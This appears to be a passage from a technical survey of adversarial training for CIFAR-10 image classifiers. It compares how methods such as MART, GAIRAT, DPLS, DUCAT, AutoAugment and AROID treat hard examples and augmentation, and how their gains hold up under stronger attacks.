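Removing the hardest fifth of the data raised robust accuracy by 1.56 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.49 points. Boundary error fell from 35.4% to 31.3%, but the ceiling on robust inaccuracy rose from 12.8% to 15.3%. Some of the new errors on unattacked images may be stable, so a method that reduces robust error may well increase robust inaccuracy.

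Any gain from removing hard examples is small and depends on the attack and the perturbation budget. With only 5,000 images removed, robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 52.56% under Adaptive Auto Attack but fell from 56.44% to 56.18% under PGD. At a budget of 2/255, removing the hardest tenth lowered robust accuracy from 83.04% to 82.70%. The harm from hard examples is therefore clearest at large budgets, where robust errors are still common, and these results give no reason to think that hard examples cause the last errors at small budgets.

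Another experiment compared the hard images' true labels with random ones. Here the accuracies are those at the end of training, after robust overfitting.

| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Replacing these images' labels with random ones lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points but hardly changed robust accuracy, so the correct labels had added almost nothing to robustness. Removing the images altogether improved robust accuracy. Random labels on the 5,000 easiest images, by contrast, steadily reduced it.

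Liu and colleagues started with the easiest 10,000 images and added harder ones in steps. The networks still benefited from the additional data, provided that training stopped early, so they concluded that removing hard images is not the best policy. Their networks never saw the removed images, whereas those of Lee and colleagues trained on them for 90 epochs first, so the hard images may have been useful before the network began to memorise them. Lee and colleagues also saw robust accuracy decline once they removed more than about a fifth of the data, and they then softened the labels of hard images instead.

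### Are the labels too confident?

Dong and colleagues tested whether a network can memorise attacked images with random labels by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. A large network trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training set, so it had enough capacity to memorise them. Plain PGD training failed to converge on the same data. Its gradients are unstable from the start, whereas TRADES includes a loss on clean images and fits those first. When Dong and colleagues started with the clean loss and gradually introduced the loss on attacked images, PGD training could memorise the random labels too.

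One proposed explanation for robust overfitting is that the network memorises labels that are too confident. A standard label assigns 100% probability to one class. If a picture lies close to the boundary between cat and dog, the right answer for an attacked version may be much less certain, even if the original label is correct, but training still pushes the network towards complete certainty.

As evidence, they found no robust overfitting at small budgets, where attacked images stay close to the originals. This result fits their explanation, but also the idea that hard images have only weak features, which a small attack cannot reverse.

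*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* attributes robust overfitting to the training objective instead. In the usual formulation, the attacker raises the same smooth loss that the trainer lowers. The paper's alternative bases the attacker's goal on the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one. Robust overfitting disappeared in the paper's experiments with this objective. If this holds generally, hard examples are not enough to cause overfitting, since the training set was the same. They could still be the images that the network memorises when trained with a flawed objective.

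### What makes an example hard

An image can have a high difficulty score because it is rare, ambiguous, mislabelled or close to a boundary. More examples of the same kind could help with a rare image, but not with one whose label is wrong.

Liu and colleagues found that the easiest CIFAR-10 airplanes in their ranking closely resembled one another, while the hardest were varied and unusual. Some of the hardest were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

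Mislabelled images cannot make up most of the hard examples, at least among the 10,000 hardest. An ordinary network trained on those alone reached 77.60% clean accuracy, less than a point below one trained on the easiest 10,000. It could hardly have done so well if most of the labels had been wrong. Rarity alone cannot explain the results either, because an image is equally rare at every perturbation budget, yet the same hard images are useful in ordinary training and useless in adversarial training at 8/255. An attacker must be able to remove or override whatever sets these images apart, which suggests that they contain weak evidence for the correct class and lie close to another class.

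The scores alone can't show whether a single image is useful. *SoK* (2023), an overview of memorisation research, notes that useful rare images and useless or mislabelled ones all strongly influence the network's prediction for themselves. The useful ones also help the network with some other image, but measuring this takes much more computation. Disagreement between people about an image's label can be another clue.

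### Errors gather in certain classes

Hard images and errors are both unevenly distributed across classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had an average clean error of 15.5% and an average robust error of 56.4%. For cats, the clean error was 32.8%, more than twice the average, and the robust error was 82.4%.

Lee and colleagues divided the classes into two groups of five by the number of hard images in each class. Robust accuracy averaged 67.62% for airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships and trucks, and 35.98% for birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs. The second group makes up half of the test set but accounts for about two thirds of the robust errors.

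Every class has 5,000 training images, so a shortage of images cannot explain this. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found that ordinary networks also do worse on some classes and that adversarial training tends to widen the gap. Neighbouring classes seem to matter. *DAFA* (2024) found that a hard class gains more from moving its boundary with similar classes than from moving its boundary with distant ones. Cats may also come in more kinds than ships, which would leave fewer examples of each kind.

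Differences between classes also complicate the removal experiments. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest tenth of the whole training set, robust accuracy under TRADES rose from 54.08% to 54.64%. When they removed the hardest tenth of each class instead, it rose only to 54.22%. The pattern was the same for three other difficulty scores, and class-balanced removal changed robust accuracy by at most about 0.1 points. Much of the small benefit therefore seems to come from training on fewer images of the difficult classes. The overall averages do not show whether those classes became more or less robust.

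## Whether to emphasise, soften or drop hard examples

Networks tend to memorise hard images during adversarial training, so researchers have tried to change how much those images count. MART and GAIRAT give hard images more weight, whereas memorisation weights give unusual ones less and DPLS makes their labels less certain. DUCAT moves attacked images into extra classes. All five methods still generate attacked images during training, but they change the loss that the network minimises.

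### MART: more weight on misclassified images

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, adversarially trained a small CIFAR-10 network that ended up misclassifying 13% of the unattacked training images. They retrained it several times, each time treating either these images or an equal number of correctly classified ones differently. Robust accuracy dropped sharply when they stopped attacking the misclassified images during training, but doing the same to the correctly classified images made little difference. An extra penalty for unstable predictions also helped more when applied to the misclassified images.

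This led them to MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), whose loss is:

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Here p(x) and p(x′) are the network's class probabilities for the original and the attacked image, and p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the original. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the most likely wrong class. KL measures how much the attack changes the probabilities. The KL term's weight is 0.02 when p_y(x) is 0.98 and 0.70, or 35 times as much, when p_y(x) is 0.30.

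As in TRADES, this term ignores the label, so it rewards stability most strongly where the network is wrong. This is the opposite of training the network to abstain on such images. The BCE term also pulls the prediction towards the right class, but MART could still increase robust inaccuracy on images that stay misclassified.

### GAIRAT: more weight near the boundary

In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) observed that even large networks struggle to fit attacked images, because they must fit a whole region around each one. As training proceeds, more and more images become hard to attack. They argued that these images can then outweigh the few that still affect where the decision boundary lies.

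Their method, GAIRAT, counts the PGD steps κ, out of a maximum of K, for which the network still classifies the image correctly. The weight on the image's loss is:

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image that the network misclassifies before the attack begins gets a weight of almost 1. One that withstands five steps gets 0.5, and one that withstands all ten gets 0.00005. GAIRAT then rescales the weights within each batch. A very large λ makes all weights equal, as in standard adversarial training. Training can also begin with equal weights, because the decision boundary is not very informative until the network has learned something.

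A mislabelled image also has a low κ. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mention that one could discard misclassified images far from the boundary as outliers, but they chose not to deal with outliers and gave all misclassified images large weights.

### Memorisation weights: less weight on unusual attacked images

Zhang, Hong and Zhao (2023), in *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, reduce the influence of unusual images under attack. During training, they maintain a codebook of 2,048 typical feature vectors, where a feature vector is the network's internal description of an image just before the final layer. The weights depend on the distance d from an image's features to the nearest entry:

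$$w_{\text{attacked}}=e^{-d/10},\qquad w_{\text{clean}}=e^{d/10}$$

At a distance of 10, the loss on the attacked image gets a weight of 0.37 and the loss on the original gets 2.72. Unusual images therefore count less when attacked and more in their original form. This fits Feldman's argument that memorising rare images helps ordinary accuracy.

The codebook learns only from images that the network currently misclassifies, with or without an attack, so a "typical" image in this method is one that resembles many other current errors. The method preserves most of the weight of common kinds of error but not of isolated ones.

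### DPLS: softer labels for harder images

Lee and colleagues leave the weights alone and change the labels, with a method called difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS). After 90 epochs of normal training, they rescale each image's count of misclassified epochs to a score s, from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest. From then on, the label gives the correct class a probability of:

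$$t=1-(1-\lambda)\,s$$

The incorrect classes share the rest of the label's probability equally. With λ = 0.5, the value used for CIFAR-10, the hardest image's label assigns 50% to the correct class and 5.6% to each of the other nine. The easiest image's label still assigns 100% to the correct class.

### One easy and one hard image

Suppose a batch contains two images. Under attack, the network gives the correct class a probability p of 0.95 on the easy image and 0.30 on the hard one. Cross-entropy pushes the correct class's score up by t − p, where t is the label's probability for that class. In standard training t is 1, so the pushes are 0.05 and 0.70, and the hard image already supplies 93% of the total.

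The table shows how the methods change these pushes in an invented example. The easy image withstands all ten attack steps and the hard one only two. The easy image is at distance 1 from the codebook and the hard one at distance 10. The hard image has a difficulty score of 0.8, so its softened label has t = 0.6. The last column shows the push on the hard image after the network has memorised it and gives it a p of 0.95 under attack.

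| Loss on attacked images | Easy image | Hard image, p = 0.30 | Hard image, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.05 | +0.70 | +0.05 |
| GAIRAT (λ = 0) | 0.00 | +1.40 | +0.05 |
| Memorisation weights | +0.05 | +0.26 | +0.02 |
| DPLS | +0.05 | +0.30 | −0.35 |

Weighting the hard image changes how fast the network fits it, but training still pushes p up until it reaches 1. With the softened label, training pushes p back down once it passes 0.6, so the network is no longer trained to be completely confident.

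Lee and colleagues tested both approaches with the same difficulty scores. Reducing the weight of hard images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 86.1%. Softening their labels raised robust accuracy to 54.03% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13%.

### Which gains survive stronger attacks

The table compares each method with the training method it modifies, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The networks differ between studies, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

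| Method and its baseline | Robust accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| MART, against PGD training | 51.81% → 53.61% | 46.74% → 46.70% (AutoAttack) |
| GAIRAT, against PGD training | 46.73% → 53.76% | 46.73% → 43.89% (PGD at the worse of two scales) |
| Memorisation weights, added to PGD training | 55.72% → 57.73% | 52.51% → 53.92% (AutoAttack) |
| Memorisation weights, added to TRADES | 55.93% → 58.72% | 53.00% → 55.60% (AutoAttack) |
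| DPLS, added to PGD training | 56.44% → 58.43% | 51.80% → 54.03% (Adaptive Auto Attack) |
| DPLS, added to TRADES | 58.46% → 59.33% | 54.08% → 55.19% (Adaptive Auto Attack) |

GAIRAT's seven-point gain becomes a loss under a modified PGD attack. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the network's class scores by ten before computing the loss that guides PGD. This never changes the predicted class, but it changes the direction in which PGD moves. Cross-entropy pushes up the score of each wrong class in proportion to its probability, and the rescaling concentrates that push on the most probable wrong class. The rescaling weakened the attack on the standard network, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% under ordinary PGD to 52.61%, so 46.73% remained its worst result. Running PGD for 200 small steps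 had barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer attack alone would not have exposed the weakness.

Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on this network. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists a smaller GAIRAT network at 33.35% under AutoAttack, a figure from another team's evaluation. In that evaluation, friendly adversarial training, which stops each attack early, reached 43.90%. Standard training reached 46.74% on the same architecture in the paper's own tests. These comparisons are not matched, but training details are unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten points. The 59% originally reported for GAIRAT under AutoAttack came from a network that had also trained on extra images.

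Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, found the same weakness in GAIRAT and in MAIL, a related weighting method. They suggest that designers targeted PGD because AutoAttack was still new. Their own method also emphasises important images, but by widening the gap between the class scores. Wang, Liu and colleagues list it at 49.40% under AutoAttack, so emphasis can work, although there is no matched baseline here for this figure.

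MART's gain disappears under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is 77.93%, compared with 82.92% for PGD training. MART therefore has about five points less boundary error but five points more clean error. This raises the upper limit on robust inaccuracy from 17.1% to 22.1%, though the results do not measure how many of the additional wrong predictions are stable. On a larger network, robust accuracy was again nearly equal, at 50.89% for MART and 50.96% for PGD training.

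The gains from memorisation weights remain under AutoAttack. The comparison with PGD training is not quite fair, because the new loss includes clean images and PGD training does not. TRADES already includes them, and the gain over TRADES was larger, at 2.6 points averaged over five runs. The weights also nearly eliminated robust overfitting in a smaller network. Its robust accuracy fell by 0.5 points between the best epoch and the last, compared with 7.5 points without the weights.

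There are no plain AutoAttack figures for DPLS, but Adaptive Auto Attack is a comparably strong test. Softening every label equally, with the same average softening as DPLS, gave only 51.99% with PGD training, so the gain depends on which labels are softened. The gain was also larger in the five difficult classes (3.5 points) than in the five easy ones (1.0 point).

Even so, PGD can greatly exaggerate the benefit of DPLS. On SVHN, DPLS raised accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under Adaptive Auto Attack. Lee and colleagues noted that this resembles gradient masking, where the gradient no longer leads the attack to existing errors.

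### DUCAT: separate classes for attacked images

Wang, Liu and colleagues questioned whether an attacked image should have to share a class with its original. They compared four adversarial training methods and found that, for more than 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, either all four resisted a ten-step PGD attack or all four failed. Up to 40% of attacked images fooled every network. They took this as a sign that the training goal is too strict. The same results would also be expected if these images contain weak evidence for their class, which would make them hard for any network to defend.

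The DUCAT method gives each class a dummy partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs. In training, the label for an unattacked cat image puts 75% on "cat" and 25% on "dummy cat", while the label for an attacked cat image puts everything on "dummy cat". When the network is in use, each dummy answer counts as its real class. Adding DUCAT to PGD training raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

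The gain in robustness was an artefact of the test. AutoAttack searches for a change that gives a class other than the correct one the top score. The easiest such change gives it to the correct class's dummy partner, which the system converts back to the correct answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues assumed that an attacker would know the network but not the conversion rule, though they conceded that repeated queries could reveal it.

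Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, tested DUCAT with an attack that takes the dummy classes into account. Robust accuracy fell to 29.52%, about 17 points below PGD training without DUCAT. For MART combined with DUCAT, it fell from 50.18% to 39.83%, also below MART alone. AutoAttack is therefore not enough when a method changes how the system turns scores into answers.

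### How many hard images to remove

Removing hard images is the simplest option, but it requires a threshold. On CIFAR-10, removing up to about the hardest 20% of images helps and removing more does harm, but Lee and colleagues found that this threshold changes with the perturbation budget. The table gives robust accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack when they removed a fixed 10%, with DPLS for comparison.

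| Training method and budget | All images | Hardest 10% removed | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 54.03% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 71.96% | 72.64% | 74.01% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 83.04% | 82.70% | 84.51% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 54.08% | 54.64% | 55.19% |
| TRADES, 4/255 | 73.50% | 73.32% | 74.47% |
| TRADES, 2/255 | 84.29% | 83.69% | 84.79% |

With TRADES, removing hard examples already does harm at 4/255, probably because a smaller budget leaves more of a hard image's evidence intact. DPLS also has a setting to choose, λ, but the choice matters less. With PGD training at 8/255, every value Lee and colleagues tried, from 0.9 down to 0.1, improved robust accuracy.

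At 2/255, where robust errors are less common, adding DPLS to PGD training removed 147 of the 1,696 robust errors in the test set. Clean errors, the images that the network gets wrong without an attack, rose by 11, so the whole gain came from making correct predictions more stable.

### Why the prescriptions conflict

The methods treat hard examples differently partly because they measure different things. MART uses the network's current confidence on the unattacked image, and GAIRAT uses the number of attack steps the image currently withstands. Memorisation weights depend on how closely an image resembles other errors, and DPLS considers how long the image has remained difficult.

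Suppose a training set contains a cat photographed from above, 200 similar cats, and a frog that someone has labelled as a ship. Early in training, the network misclassifies both the first cat and the frog, so MART and GAIRAT emphasise both. The extra weight on the cat helps the network classify the other 200 and similar cats in the test set, but the extra weight on the frog teaches it nothing that generalises and may make other frogs easier to attack. By epoch 90, the network may have misclassified the cat 30 times and the frog 90 times, so DPLS softens the frog's label much more. The frog is also likely to be further from the codebook, unless the dataset contains many similar mistakes.

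Up-weighting therefore helps only if an image contains something that generalises, and a snapshot of the network's errors cannot show whether it does.

MART's opening experiment, in which the misclassified images mattered a great deal, is compatible with the pruning results because Wang, Zou and colleagues kept those images in training without attacking them, rather than removing them. Training on unattacked images encourages the network to rely on weak features that an attacker can reverse, and removing the images avoids this. Also, the 13% of images that one small network misclassified at the end of training may not be the ones that stay difficult throughout.

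The two approaches can work together. When Lee and colleagues added DPLS to MART, using difficulty scores from a TRADES network, robust accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack rose from 52.19% to 53.2%. With scores from MART itself, it rose only to 52.84%, possibly because MART's extra emphasis on hard images distorts the scores.

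## Data augmentation: when AutoAugment and other transformations help

Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the training images, made with transformations that should keep the label valid, so the network has less opportunity to memorise any one version. Reweighting hard images or softening their labels changes how much they count, but leaves the 50,000 training images themselves unchanged.

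Data augmentation reliably helps ordinary training. Researchers long disagreed about whether it helped adversarial training at all, partly because they measured robustness with different attacks.

### Common transformations

Most adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already uses two simple transformations. Random cropping adds four blank pixels to each side of the image and cuts out a random 32-by-32 window, which shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. Horizontal flipping mirrors half of the images. The 81 possible windows, each with or without a flip, give 162 versions of each image, and 200 passes through the data would use about 115 of them.

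Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that even a change as small as random cropping raised a network's robust accuracy from 42.27%, without augmentation, to 53.66%.

Cutout blanks out a square region of the image. CutMix fills a region with part of another training image and mixes the two labels in proportion to their areas. If part of a truck picture covers a quarter of a cat picture, the label becomes 75% cat and 25% truck. MixUp blends two whole images, like a double exposure, along with their labels.

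### How AutoAugment chooses its transformations

*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) replaces hand-picked transformations with an automated search over 16 image operations, including rotating, shearing, shifting, inverting the colours, and changing the contrast or brightness. For each operation it uses, the search picks one of 11 probabilities of applying it and one of 10 strengths.

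A policy consists of five sub-policies, each made up of two operations in a fixed order. One sub-policy for the house numbers in SVHN shears the image with probability 0.9 at strength 7, then inverts its colours with probability 0.8. It applies both operations to 72% of the images it handles and leaves 2% unchanged. During training, the program picks a sub-policy at random for every image in every batch, so the same picture looks different from one pass to the next.

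There are about 2.9 × 10³² possible policies, far too many to try them all. The search works as follows:

1. A small network called the controller proposes a policy.
2. A small image classifier trains from scratch on images altered by that policy.
3. The classifier's accuracy on held-out images serves as a reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the controller to make successful choices more likely.

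The controller tried about 15,000 policies per dataset. Cubuk and colleagues then merged the best five into a final policy with 25 sub-policies. On CIFAR-10, the search took 5,000 GPU hours, although each classifier trained on only 4,000 images. The final policy gave a clean error of 1.5%, compared with the previous record of 2.1%.

The CIFAR-10 policy mostly changes colour and contrast. The SVHN policy uses more geometric changes and often inverts colours, which does not change the digits in a house number.

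The AutoAugment search selected a policy for its clean accuracy after ordinary training, without measuring robustness. Repeating the search with adversarial training would take tens of thousands of GPU hours, because every training step would include an attack. Researchers have instead reused the published policy, which may not suit adversarial training.

### Where augmentation enters a training step

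In adversarial training, the transformation comes before the attack. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, write the loss for one image as:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(T(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

T is a randomly chosen transformation. The trainer applies it to the image x, runs PGD on the result, and updates the network using the attacked copy and the original label.

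The perturbation budget therefore applies to the transformed copy. If T brightens a red value from 100 to 130, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move it anywhere from 122 to 138. The attacker's budget stays the same, but the network has to give stable predictions around many more points.

Strong augmentation makes the training set harder to fit, so it can turn overfitting into underfitting, where the network does poorly even on its training data.

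*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that AutoAugment shifts attacked images further than unattacked ones. It measured the shift by comparing images before and after augmentation using FID, which measures the statistical difference between two sets of images in a network's internal features. The paper conjectures that complex augmentation cannot improve adversarial training unless the method accounts for this difference in shift.

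### Augmentation against early stopping

Early stopping is the natural baseline for data augmentation, because it avoids most of the damage from robust overfitting with almost no extra work. Rice and colleagues tested Cutout and MixUp on a ResNet-18, a fairly small network. Without either method, the best checkpoint had a robust error of 46.7%. With Cutout, the best checkpoint also had an error of 46.7%, which rose to 48.8% by the end of training. With MixUp, the error rose from 46.3% at the best checkpoint to 49.1% at the end. They tried a range of strengths for both methods, but weak settings did not prevent overfitting and strong ones made the network underfit.

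Tack and colleagues found more benefit from AutoAugment, which they combined with cropping, flipping and Cutout. Under a ten-step PGD attack, robust overfitting largely disappeared and even the best checkpoint became more robust. They attributed this to the greater variety of the training images.

They also added a consistency loss, which penalises differences between the model's predictions on two randomly augmented copies of an image, each attacked separately. This raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 55.18% to 56.38%. Applying the same penalty to unattacked copies raised clean accuracy from 85.41% to 88.01% but lowered robust accuracy to 53.11%.

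Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, repeated the AutoAugment experiment and measured robustness with AutoAttack. With AutoAugment, the network had 48.71% robust accuracy at the end of training. With only cropping and flipping, robust accuracy peaked at 48.21% and ended at 42.46%. AutoAugment prevented most of the overfitting, but it beat early stopping by only half a point, about one standard deviation across baseline runs. On a much narrower network, it did worse than the baseline.

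Evaluation with PGD overstated the gain and also ranked the wrong checkpoint as best. Li and Spratling list 48.57% for Tack and colleagues' full method at the end of training on the same architecture, no better than AutoAugment alone.

Inconsistent terminology added to the confusion. Some earlier studies seem to have used "AutoAugment" to mean only the colour and shape operations, while Tack and colleagues also included cropping, flipping and Cutout.

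### Why weight averaging helped

Rebuffi and colleagues obtained much larger gains by combining augmentation with weight averaging. After each training step, this method updates a running average θ′ of the network's weights θ:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Training continues with θ, but evaluation uses θ′. With τ = 0.999, the average mostly reflects the last 1,000 steps, or about ten passes through CIFAR-10 at the batch size of 512 that Rebuffi and colleagues used.

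The table shows robust accuracy for a WideResNet-28-10, a large network with 36 million weights. The attack combined two parts of AutoAttack with another strong gradient attack.

| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Random cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

Without averaging, CutMix was slightly worse than cropping, which is consistent with the earlier failures. Averaging added about five points to CutMix but less than one to cropping.

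Rebuffi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing weight averaging to an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. An ensemble works best when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. With CutMix, robust accuracy stayed level late in training, while the individual errors kept changing. Among three snapshots from one run, tested on 10,000 images, each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the others made. Combining the snapshots can correct many of these errors.

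With cropping alone, robust overfitting makes the later snapshots worse, so a long average includes many poor networks. The best τ for cropping was 0.9925, or only about 133 steps. With CutMix, longer averages always did better within the range tested.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained two CutMix networks separately and averaged their predictions, which gave 56.35%, 3.8 points more than a single network. Averaging weights is equivalent to averaging predictions if the output changes linearly with the weights, and the researchers argue that adversarially trained networks come close to this.

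This account does not explain every result. Averaging improved the network trained without augmentation by 7.5 points, even though training without augmentation overfits badly.

The largest network, with 267 million weights, reached 60.07% robust accuracy with CutMix and averaging, a record in 2021 for training without external data. It reached 57.17% with cropping and averaging. CutMix lowered its clean error by 1.2 points and its boundary error by 1.7. On a ResNet-18, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but also raised clean error from 16.9% to 19.4%. Boundary error fell by 4.3 points, while the upper limit on robust inaccuracy rose.

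The choice of transformation also mattered. With averaging, MixUp improved on cropping by only 0.9 points. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending images destroys fine local detail, which CutMix preserves within each patch. On SVHN, CutMix gained only half a point, because its images often contain several digits and a pasted patch can add more.

### Hardness and diversity

Li and Spratling wanted to know why some augmentations help adversarial training without weight averaging and others do not. They separated two properties that usually increase together. Hardness is how much a transformation lowers the robust accuracy of a network that trained without it:

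$$\text{hardness}=\frac{\text{robust accuracy on original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on transformed test images}}$$

The reference network had 46.93% robust accuracy. Rotating the test images by 3 degrees lowered this to about 45% (a hardness of 1.04), and rotating them by 31 degrees lowered it to about 15% (a hardness of 3.1).

Diversity is how much the transformed copies differ from one another. Li and Spratling varied it without changing hardness by comparing Cutout squares of the same size that either stayed in one place throughout training or moved at random. Random positions greatly reduced robust overfitting and raised both clean and robust accuracy at the end of training. Drawing from a larger pool of equally hard transformations had the same effects. Varying the strength around a fixed average improved clean accuracy for almost all transformations but clearly improved robustness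 for only three.

Slightly harder augmentation could improve both clean and robust accuracy. As hardness increased further, clean accuracy began to fall while robust accuracy kept rising, and eventually both fell, even though overfitting decreased. Small networks reached that point at lower hardness. The best Cutout square was 20 pixels wide for the ResNet-18 but 8 for the narrow network, so AutoAugment with its standard 16-pixel Cutout was probably too hard for the narrow network.

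The hardness measure does not always predict whether an augmentation helps. Removing almost all colour made test images easier to attack, but training on such images was no better than training without augmentation. Li and Spratling suggest that turning every picture grey reduces diversity.

They used these findings to design IDBH ("improved diversity and balanced hardness"). It flips the image, crops a region and moves it to a random position, applies a mild colour or shape change, and erases a random rectangle. They tuned the hardness by searching 80 combinations of settings. The table shows the results for the ResNet-18 under AutoAttack.

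| Augmentation | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping | 82.50% | 48.21% | 42.46% |
| AutoAugment | 83.41% | 49.15% | 48.71% |
| IDBH | 83.96% | 50.74% | 49.99% |

Even at the end of training, the IDBH network was 1.8 points more robust than the baseline's best checkpoint. Augmentation alone can therefore beat early stopping, contrary to the earlier findings. A milder version of IDBH reached 51.73% robust accuracy with weight averaging. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) combined IDBH with a different training recipe and found no drop between the best and final checkpoints.

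Other experiments also suggest that variety matters. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) used a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes and tested the operations in RandAugment, a simpler relative of AutoAugment that picks operations at random. Only the contrast operation improved robustness when used alone. Three others clearly reduced it, including two that AutoAugment uses most on CIFAR-10, yet all three helped as part of the full mix.

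In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) questioned how much newer augmentations contribute to robustness, since earlier studies had always combined them with classical ones such as flips and rotations. They tested five augmentation methods at ten probabilities. The newer methods improved robustness only when combined with classical ones and reduced it when used alone. The share of images augmented also had a significant effect, although most earlier studies had tested only one setting.

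### AROID: choosing transformations for each image

AutoAugment and IDBH apply the same policy to every image throughout training. Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023), in *AROID*, instead train a second network that chooses transformations for each image and adapts as the classifier improves. It scores a transformed copy x̂ of an image x by:

$$\underbrace{L(\hat{x}_{\text{attacked}})-L(\hat{x})}_{\text{vulnerability}}\;-\;\lambda\,\underbrace{\big(L_0(\hat{x})-L_0(x)\big)}_{\text{affinity}}$$

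Vulnerability is how much an attack raises the classifier's loss on the copy. Affinity is how much the transformation raises the loss L₀ of a fixed network trained on unaltered images. The score therefore favours copies that are easy to attack but still look like normal images.

Suppose a rotated copy has a vulnerability of 1.2 and an affinity of 0.4, and a badly distorted copy has 1.5 and 2.5. With λ = 0.3, their scores are 1.08 and 0.75, so the rotation wins even though the distorted copy is more vulnerable. (The numbers are invented.)

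After every five updates of the classifier, the policy network tries eight sets of transformations on each image in a batch and makes those with above-average scores more likely. A diversity term penalises very high and very low probabilities. Without it, the policy collapsed onto a few transformations, and the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 50.57% to 22.47%.

AROID took about 9.5 hours on an A100 GPU to find a policy for that network, compared with 413 hours for IDBH. AutoAugment's search took 5,000 hours, but on an older GPU, so that comparison is less exact. AutoAugment's search also needs to be run only once, whereas AROID normally learns a new policy in each training run, which increases computation by up to 44%. Reusing a saved policy can avoid most of this extra computation. On a WideResNet-34-10, a reused policy gave 55.61% robust accuracy, compared with 55.91% for one learned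 during the run.

Li and colleagues used AutoAttack to compare the main methods on CIFAR-10 with that network. The boundary errors in the table are calculated from the accuracies they reported.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best → end | Boundary error, best → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping | 85.8% | 52.2% → 46.6% | 33.6% → 39.6% |
| Cutout | 86.9% | 52.8% → 51.0% | 34.1% → 36.4% |
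| CutMix | 86.8% | 53.3% → 49.8% | 33.5% → 37.7% |
| AutoAugment | 87.7% | 54.6% → 54.0% | 33.1% → 34.7% |
| IDBH | 88.6% | 55.2% → 53.4% | 33.4% → 35.5% |
| AROID | 88.9% | 55.9% → 55.0% | 33.0% → 34.2% |

At the end of training, augmentation mainly reduces boundary error, because it prevents the late rise that comes with robust overfitting. At the best checkpoints, boundary error is about 33% or 34% for every method. AROID beats the baseline by 3.7 points at these checkpoints, with about 3.1 points coming from lower clean error and only 0.6 from lower boundary error. So with early stopping, augmentation helps mostly by making the network more accurate on unattacked images. These are net figures, and individual images may have moved in either direction.

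Lower clean error also lowers the upper limit on robust inaccuracy, from 14.2% for the baseline to 12.3% with AutoAugment and 11.1% with AROID. AutoAugment is therefore a reasonable choice for Merkli and colleagues' training against robust inaccuracy, but the comparison does not measure how many of the remaining wrong predictions are stable.

A deeper network with 42% more weights reached only 52.98% robust accuracy with cropping and flipping, so the added size did not make up for weaker augmentation. But AutoAugment's advantage depended on the training method. With TRADES on a ResNet-18, it gave 48.64% robust accuracy, below the 49.10% from cropping and flipping, while AROID reached 51.33%. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, AutoAugment raised robust accuracy from 36.22% to 37.80%, and AROID to 40.40%.

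The augmentations rank differently under PGD than under AutoAttack. CutMix had the highest accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, at 60.1%, but only 53.3% under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues see this as a sign of gradient masking.

### Augmentation when errors are already rare

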